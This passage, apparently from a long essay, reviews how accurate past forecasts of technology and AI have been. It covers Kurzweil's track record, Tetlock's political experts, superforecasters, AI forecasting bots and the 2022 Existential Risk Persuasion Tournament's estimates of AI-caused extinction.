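A strict judge could also fail the prediction on the grounds that the internet isn't "central", since its data sit on millions of separate machines. The same report predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Like many early predictions of machine intelligence, this one can't be graded without first deciding what the words mean. The report also forecast a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984. Soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942, so the researchers assumed they had misunderstood the experts.

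Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, she may be well calibrated or overconfident, depending on whether she was 50% or 90% confident in them. We can't tell which from words such as "likely", because people use them for very different probabilities.

Another obstacle is the lack of a baseline. Nobody polled informed readers in 1967 about the hundred items in *The Year 2000*, so we can't tell whether the items would have seemed daring or obvious to them. Chance can't serve as the baseline either, because there is no natural rate at which a random guess about human hibernation comes true. It can when the questions are more symmetrical, as in a study Kott and Perconti cite of 18 possible developments in mental health care. Forecasters in 1981 said that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not, and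 they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, though a reader in 1981 with no training in psychiatry might have known it too.

The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found that even the sponsors of the most prominent long-range forecasts never seem to have checked them. Kahn's biographer wrote that *The Year 2000* established Kahn as the leader of futurology, but Albright's judges didn't grade the book until almost twenty years after his death.

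### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is unusual among futurists because he claims a numerical track record. By a widely repeated count, 115 of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded the predictions of well-known futurists, checked the Wikipedia list that an article cited for this figure and found that 7% of the predictions on it were accurate.

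Kurzweil's and Luu's scores for Kurzweil's predictions differ twelvefold, which shows how much the score depends on the grader. Kurzweil has an obvious interest in marking himself generously, and Luu may have been too strict in places, since he worked alone and had to interpret many loosely worded claims. A panel of judges who didn't know whose predictions they were grading would be better than either. But a few of Kurzweil's predictions are precise enough to check without a panel.

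In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed one year per year, at which point people could, on average, expect to keep living. Luu points out that the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is little evidence of how long anyone can live. By 2016, 15 years after his first forecast, Kurzweil had moved the date back 18 years, to 2029.

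A high score isn't necessarily strong evidence of forecasting skill either. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for bets against other people's extreme predictions. Such bets take judgement about which predictions are foolish, but they are close to forecasting no change. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, although Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book of predictions.

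### How to extend a trend

Kurzweil made his forecasts by extending trends, and the methods that did best in Mullins's table also rely on extending trends. Whether this approach works depends largely on which trend the forecaster chooses and how much error she allows for.

One of the most useful is Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in the 1930s. It holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. If x is that total, and the product cost C₀ when the total was x₀, then

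cost = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b),

where b sets the size of the fall. With b = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. Suppose a battery costs $100 after a factory has made 1,000 of them. It will cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. After ten doublings, or about a million batteries, it will cost $11.

To get a date from the law, the forecaster also has to predict how fast production will grow. If total production doubles every two years, the battery will cost $11 in 20 years, or in 40 if production doubles every four years. If the cost fell by 15% per doubling instead of 20%, the battery would still cost about $20 after ten doublings. Many products don't follow the law at all. Solar panels became roughly 10% cheaper each year for decades, while coal and nuclear power showed no comparable decline.

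A forecaster can also use the past to work out how wrong she is likely to be. Suppose the yearly changes in the logarithm of a cost vary around their average with a standard deviation s, and that each year's change is unrelated to the last. If she has m years of data and forecasts h years ahead, the variance of her error is

s²(h + h²/m).

The first term comes from the ups and downs of future years. The second comes from estimating the trend from limited data, and it grows faster because an error in the slope pushes the forecast further off every year. If s = 0.15 and she uses ten years of data to forecast the next ten, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 10) = 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.67, which is a factor of about two in either direction. If a technology costs $100 today and its cost falls by 10% a year, she should forecast about $35 but give only a two-thirds chance that the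 cost will be between $18 and $68.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared earlier forecasts by energy specialists and trend models with what six energy technologies actually cost in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six. Their ranges were also much more likely to include the true cost, so the specialists had been too sure of themselves. Both the models and the specialists expected costs to fall less than they did for almost every technology. Kahn and Wiener had been too optimistic, so overconfident forecasts about technology can err in either direction.

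Specialists may still know when a trend is about to end, even if past data doesn't show it. When Kurzweil was predicting that computers would improve at an ever faster rate, chips had been improving faster than usual for a few years. But according to Luu, semiconductor engineers widely expected this to end and knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Lecturers were already telling undergraduates about it.

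### A technology still on its way

Specialists' forecasts about quantum computing show that some of Muehlhauser's obstacles can be avoided. Every year since 2019, the Global Risk Institute in Toronto has asked specialists how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, within a day. They answer for several periods, the shortest being five years. The question is precise and the answers are probabilities, so outsiders can score the forecasts once each period ends. The first five-year forecasts came due in 2024, when no such machine existed, and the first ten-year forecasts come due in 2029.

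Repeating the question also shows whether the expected date is getting closer. If specialists gave a 20% chance within ten years in every survey, the date would seem to move back a year each year, as Kurzweil's date for longer lives did. For quantum computing, at least one part of the problem has become easier. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking this encryption would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million, although the calculation would take days instead of hours. This roughly twentyfold reduction came from better methods alone, so a forecast based only on the growth in qubits would have missed it.

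### Did specialists do better?

The most direct answer comes from Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, who compared Americans' predictions over those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Specific expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made at most a small one. People also did significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself. That supports the distinction between capability forecasts and impact forecasts, and Mullins's results point the same way: only 18% of the forecasts about the economy succeeded, compared with 37% of those about technology. (Most of the economic forecasts used scenarios, though, which did poorly in general.)

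Luu reached almost the opposite conclusion about expertise. The people whose predictions held up best, such as Microsoft's early leaders and the programmer Steve Yegge, knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. The futurists mostly applied a few big ideas to fields they knew only superficially. But Luu took the futurists from Wikipedia's list and chose the others from memory because they had good records. If he had chosen specialists the same way he chose futurists, he would have found some who were badly wrong. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of Ken Olsen, a pioneer of minicomputers, who greatly underestimated the demand for computers.

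Both conclusions could be right if expertise helps with some parts of a forecast and not others. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its author's reading, not on scoring, suggests that futurists were fairly good at predicting what would be feasible but too optimistic about when. They were poor at predicting which inventions would sell and how these would affect society. One reader gave the example of airships. People foresaw them long before anyone could build one, but expected them to capture cities and destroy navies. These predictions failed because of details such as the strength of the frame and the drag of the wind, which engineers could only learn by building airships.

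That fits AI researchers' position reasonably well, but the evidence for it is thin. Albright, Kott and Perconti, Fye and Mullins all used specialists or researchers to grade old forecasts, but none had answers from both specialists and outsiders to the same questions on the same date. When one list of forecasts was more accurate than another, the reason could have been the forecasters' knowledge, their method, the decade or the difficulty of the subject.

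Lists of old predictions also leave out everything that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. They think that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never comes, because an enemy's new weapon could take a country by surprise. To measure such failures, a researcher would have to start with the technologies that appeared and look for people who had expected them. Comparing specialists with outsiders requires asking both groups beforehand, as in the 2022 XPT, which included questions about the future of hydrogen and carbon capture.

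## Specialists against skilled generalists outside AI

Philip Tetlock began asking specialists and outsiders the same questions in the 1980s to learn how well political experts could forecast politics. He collected their answers for almost twenty years before publishing the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

### Tetlock's political experts

The 284 experts in *Expert Political Judgment* worked in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins. Tetlock asked each expert about four countries, two inside their specialty and two outside it. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as the governing party losing, keeping or increasing its majority at the next election. The experts said how likely each outcome was, and Tetlock waited to see what happened.

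Tetlock's experts did only slightly better than someone who gives each outcome a one-in-three chance. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock, events they gave little or no chance happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about 27% of the time. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins adds that simply predicting that the recent past would continue beat the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat them by far more.

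The economist Bryan Caplan objected that this was a harsh test. The questions were hard, and the answer options excluded absurd forecasts, such as economic growth of a million per cent, which made random guessing look better than it is. Berkeley undergraduates also answered some of the questions and did much worse than the experts.

The experts in Tetlock's book were no more accurate about the countries they specialized in than about the others. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research checked the book for *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that the "dilettantes" in its main comparison were experts with doctorates in a neighbouring field. A China specialist could forecast Canadian politics about as well as a Canada specialist could. People often retell this result as laypeople beating experts, and in Kahneman and Klein's version specialists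 did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The equivalent for AI would be to compare machine-learning researchers with economists, not with the general public.

The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they had studied. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who combined many small, sometimes conflicting ideas. The foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more. After a surprise, foxes revised their forecasts by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities implied, and hedgehogs by 19%. If those probabilities implied a drop from 80% to 40%, the average fox would have gone down to about 56% and the average hedgehog to about 72%.

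### How quickly accuracy fell

Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and others have cited the project as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. The figures that Open Philanthropy took from the book show a much smaller decline. Short-term here means one or two years, and long-term usually three to five:

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes that forecasters predicted |
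|---|---|---|
| Experts in their own field, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts in their own field, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Experts outside their field, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Experts outside their field, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Specialists had a small advantage in short-term forecasts but none in longer-term ones. But even their short-term forecasts weren't very accurate, so they had little accuracy to lose. The book also had almost nothing on forecasts of ten years or more, because the dates for most of them hadn't arrived yet.

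A few of them have now. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked small groups which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other always gives the base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better:

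| Question | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

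Specialists clearly did better on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that tested a weapon, compared with 52% from non-specialists, and they gave lower probabilities than non-specialists to countries that didn't. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they weren't just more alarmed than everyone else. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

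Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, possibly because a sudden war can move a border, while a nuclear weapon takes years of work on reactors and enrichment plants, which people who follow the subject can see.

The evidence for the specialists' advantage is thin. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters were specialists in nuclear proliferation, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, so the result depends heavily on the forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They present the study as evidence that long-range forecasting skill is possible, not that it is common.

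### How Good Judgment found its superforecasters

In the IARPA tournament, Tetlock and Mellers selected people by their scores instead of their credentials. At the end of each year, they grouped the most accurate 2% of their forecasters into teams and called them superforecasters.

Those people became more accurate the following year. Some of them must have been lucky, but if luck had been the whole explanation, their scores would have fallen back to the average, as crashes did at the county's 53 worst junctions. Working in a team with other good forecasters probably helped, so the improvement doesn't measure individual talent alone.

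The forecasters were ordinary only in that forecasting wasn't their job. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The participants were above average in both intelligence and political knowledge. *Crowd Prediction Systems* estimates that finding the best forecasters takes thousands of people answering hundreds of questions over several years.

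Most of the forecasts were about events one to six months away. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability would be between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. About a year before a question closed, regular forecasters were on the right side of 50% roughly as often as if they had guessed at random. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This suggests that they might also be skilled at forecasting more than a year ahead, but the tournament didn't test that.

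### Did they beat the experts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. Somebody leaked a result of this kind to a *Washington Post* columnist in 2013. People usually support the claim with an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the two groups on the same questions. The best Good Judgment method had an error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' 0.23.

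But the two groups had combined their forecasts in different ways. The analysts used a prediction market, in which people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Good Judgment asked its forecasters for probabilities and gave more weight to forecasters with better records. It then moved the average closer to 0% or 100%, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so a plain average tends to be too cautious. One way is to square the odds. If the average is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

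Most of the gap between the amateurs and the analysts disappears when the same method is used for both. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Leech and Yagudin, Institute for Progress, 2023) reports that the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison was 10%, which was not statistically significant. A plain average of the amateurs' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

The study didn't test superforecasters separately either. Good Judgment's winning method drew on thousands of regular forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters, and Good Judgment has said it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The analysts also weren't necessarily specialists in what they were forecasting, because they could choose their questions. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble.

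Secret information can also matter a great deal. In December 2021 American intelligence officials warned that Russia might invade Ukraine, and they later called the risk very high. Metaculus users didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022, shortly before the invasion. One case can't settle which group forecasts better, but it illustrates that skill at weighing public evidence can't replace access to secret information.

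Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. Some of these studies used experts who had aims other than accuracy, or too few experts to produce a good combined forecast. Only one compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, on 217 questions about infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, and people who were both did best. These experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

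Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They think the best forecasters probably have a small advantage over experts too, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Skilled forecasters' scores are public, so someone looking for advice can find one of the best, but they may have to settle for an average expert because nobody has scored the experts.

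### Predicting experiments and a pandemic

Forecasting contests in science make it easier to give everybody the same information. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published one in 2018. They had paid thousands of online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, with different incentives such as extra pay or a donation to charity. They then asked 208 academics, along with students and online workers, to predict how hard people had worked under 15 of these arrangements.

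The academics estimated how well each incentive worked more accurately than the non-experts did, but DellaVigna and Pope found that the academics were no better at ranking the incentives. The opposite was true of nuclear reactors, where the engineers' ranking of dangers held up better than their numerical estimates. This is probably because everyone has some experience of what makes people work, while very few people have any experience of reactor valves.

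DellaVigna and Pope found that the academics with more citations, a higher rank or a more relevant field were no more accurate than the rest. The average of the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Some non-experts who did well on part of the task then beat the academics on the rest of it. Good Judgment's superforecasters had similarly kept up their scores from one year to the next.

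The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test. Pandemics had happened before, but this virus was new and nobody knew how governments and the public would respond. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to predict four figures for the end of that year. The experts were more accurate than the laypeople, even those who were best with numbers.

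The experts still greatly underestimated the pandemic. For each of the four figures, they also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. If they had been well calibrated, three of the four ranges would have contained it on average, but only 1.8 did. The Reactor Safety Study's engineers and the energy specialists who predicted technology costs also gave ranges that were too narrow.

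This study compared experts with the public, so it can't show how the experts would have done against skilled forecasters. The Institute for Progress reports that the combined forecasts of Metaculus users beat those of a panel of experts on American cases and deaths. The two results are compatible if knowledge of disease and practice at forecasting both help. That would also explain why people with both did best on the 217 questions.

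### AI systems as forecasters

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested the leading language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models seemed more accurate than the site's ordinary users but were much less accurate than its best forecasters.

A year later the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest between AI systems and superforecasters. Its July 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ranks a system from Cassi AI above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. But the institute last collected forecasts from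 superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new forecasts from them in autumn 2026.

Metaculus compared people and AI systems between January and May 2026. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals' combined forecast won by 1.25 points, which means roughly that the bots gave the correct answers 1% less probability. The margin of error ranged from a 4.87-point win for the professionals to a 2.37-point win for the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. As individuals, the professionals remained better, and nine of the ten outscored every bot.

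These bots have no professional experience in any field and no secret information. If they can nearly match the best human forecasters, then success in these contests probably depends mostly on finding public information, starting from a sensible base rate and not being overconfident. In its instructions, Metaculus reminds its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is good for forecasting car deliveries but much less useful for an event that would end the status quo, because every forecaster already knows that such an event has never happened and still has to decide how much that matters.

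### Why these scores say little about unprecedented events

Doing well on questions with answers between 10% and 90% shows that a forecaster can tell 30% from 60%, but not that she can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, which is what people disagree about when they discuss extinction. Tetlock's long-range questions had a similar limit. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if a probability felt closer to zero than to 10%. Zero made up 65% of their answers, and it could have meant anything from impossible to about 1 in 20.

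In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, but no country had used one in war since then. The first two periods have ended without a nuclear attack. The forecasts for the other two can't be scored yet, but one can check whether they are consistent with the same people's answers for ten years. If the chance is p in ten years and the risk stays constant, the chance in T years is

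1 − (1 − p)^(T/10).

The table applies this to each group's average ten-year forecast:

| Period | Specialists' forecast | Implied by their 10-year forecast | Non-specialists' forecast | Implied by their 10-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists were much more consistent. For the others' forecasts to be consistent, they would have to believe that the risk would fall sharply after the first ten years. More probably, they hadn't worked out how quickly a risk adds up. This check is rough, because it uses averages and there were only 11 specialists, but it works for events that have never happened because it tests the reasoning. It can't show that the specialists' 5% was right, since someone who said 0.05% could be just as consistent.

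The specialists have scored better so far, with an average Brier score of 0.01 for the first two periods, compared with 0.06 for the others, because they gave lower probabilities to a war that didn't happen. If it had happened by 2007, the same forecasts would have given the specialists the worse score, 0.85 compared with 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of getting through all 25 years without a nuclear attack, and in that case the specialists would have the same scores they have now.

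## Specialists against skilled generalists on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions about AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate. They answered 172 questions about dates from the next few years to 2100. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on those in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

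### How the tournament worked

The participants first made their forecasts alone. Next, they discussed them in separate groups of specialists and superforecasters. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

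Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers instead paid participants for persuading each other, predicting smaller events that might come before a catastrophe, and guessing what other participants would say.

The organizers chose the specialists for their publications and work history, so they weren't necessarily people who build AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, raised two other concerns. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential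 risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The XPT is therefore better evidence about people who study the dangers of AI than about AI researchers in general.

### Four questions about AI progress

Three of the AI questions that have been resolved asked about benchmark scores. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting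 tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists were less surprised. These probabilities give the specialists an average logarithmic score of −1.55 and the superforecasters −2.60. If the four outcomes had been independent, the specialists' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. But all four depended largely on whether language models would keep improving quickly. Someone who was right about that would have done well on every question, so the specialists' better score is closer to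 one success than to four.

Other questions also favoured the specialists. In a demanding version of the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The median superforecaster expected an AI to pass it in 2060, and the median specialist expected 2045. Alexander considered GPT-4, released in March 2023, already close to passing. He also mentioned a leaked training cost of $63 million for GPT-4, well above the $35 million that superforecasters had expected for 2024.

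Still, the original XPT report, which Alexander quotes, found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of how AI would score on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030. Perhaps both groups expected similar progress, but the specialists gave more weight to the possibility that it would be very fast.

### Knowledge or optimism?

The obvious explanation is that the specialists knew more about AI. By 2022 anyone who followed the field had seen language models improve for several years as companies made them larger. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters suspected the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. One of them thought AI might never understand causes, but reconsidered after McCluskey pointed to existing research on the subject.

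The climate questions suggest another explanation. They asked about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air. Both groups were too optimistic, and this time the specialists were further from the truth:

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
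| Carbon dioxide removed, in tonnes | 10,000 | 320,000 | 600,000 |

Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. AI then progressed faster than either group expected, and the two climate technologies progressed more slowly. Someone who knew nothing about AI or hydrogen, but always assumed that new technology would arrive early, would have looked like an expert on AI but forecast hydrogen badly.

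Specialists may be optimistic about their own fields because people tend to enter fields they think have a future. They also hear about every promising result from colleagues, while outsiders mostly remember the promises that came to nothing. Optimism and knowledge could both have helped the AI specialists, and we can't separate their effects using four questions on which AI did better than people expected. We would also need questions on which AI did worse than expected, to see whether the specialists predicted those results too.

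### Other forecasts that AI overtook

In mid-2021, a year before the XPT, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on some of the same benchmarks. He asked professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7%, and that many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. The XPT began in June 2022, and its participants still underestimated future progress on MATH.

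Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the next round, and they were quite accurate. The best MATH score in 2023 was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was 86.4%, and he had given a 66% chance to that score or lower. He knew the field, but he had also just seen forecasters make a large error on the same benchmarks. Kahneman and Klein consider such quick, clear feedback necessary for expertise.

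*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that experts in general underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The opposite happened in the XPT, so specialists don't reliably expect more progress than forecasters do or predict it more accurately. Steinhardt's success on two questions is also weak evidence of how well his colleagues forecast.

Forecasts about AI can go out of date while they are still being collected. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists when an AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this after 2030. When researchers gave the test to existing models, they found that one had already reached that level.

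The same specialists' median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI had already passed it, so the higher estimate applied. The specialists' knowledge of biology may have made the fivefold increase a sensible estimate, but it didn't help them forecast when AI would pass the test.

### Accuracy across all the subjects

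When the institute scored all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among XPT participants.

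Individuals in both groups, though, failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions suited the formulas because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, specialists claim to know when a trend will break, and that knowledge didn't noticeably improve their accuracy on these questions.

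Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, and none that it beat the trend. A government that wants to forecast AI over the next two years would therefore probably gain more from asking thirty people and taking the median than from finding out which of them are specialists.

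### The estimates of extinction

The XPT is best known for its estimates of catastrophe by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median answers were:

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
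| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The last row compares AI specialists with superforecasters. The specialists gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving until 2100 and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%, so their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about eight. If humanity does survive, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, the ratio of the two survival probabilities.

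Alexander observes that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened. That fits the pandemic questions, for which participants could consult centuries of records, but it fits nuclear war less well. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups closer on nuclear risk than on any other risk, at least in percentage points, even though no nuclear war has ever killed a tenth of humanity.

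The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores are almost no help in choosing between the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates for every risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. But a score for predicting others' answers may partly measure how typical a person's own opinions are. If everyone assumes that others think much as they do, people with common opinions will predict the group better than people with unusual ones, whoever is right about AI.

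Karger and colleagues also noticed that the most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proven wrong. This is plausible, but the pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable than it was in 2022. Someone who believed that would have no reason to expect anything unusual by 2024.

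### Why discussion changed so few minds

Four months of debate hardly changed either side's views. McCluskey thought the organizers had spread the discussion over too many questions and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant complained that comments arrived so late that he had forgotten his own reasoning.

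When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their estimates. Yet Alexander reports that over roughly the same period, forecasters on Metaculus raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. Metaculus users are also mostly generalists, so general forecasting skill doesn't lead people to one answer about AI.

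The institute then ran a smaller project with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours on the subject, they had barely converged, though Karger believes they understood each other's arguments by the end.

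The sceptics expected AI to become very capable. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work, and the worried group gave 88%. The XPT's superforecasters also thought extinction unlikely even if AI became very capable. When the institute asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

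So most of the disagreement about extinction is about how an AI would behave, how governments and companies would respond, and how hard it is to kill everyone. AI researchers know more about whether AGI is coming, but convincing every sceptic that it is would still leave most of the gap in place. Participants who feared AI more also tended to fear engineered diseases and nuclear weapons more, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from different general views of how fragile the world is.

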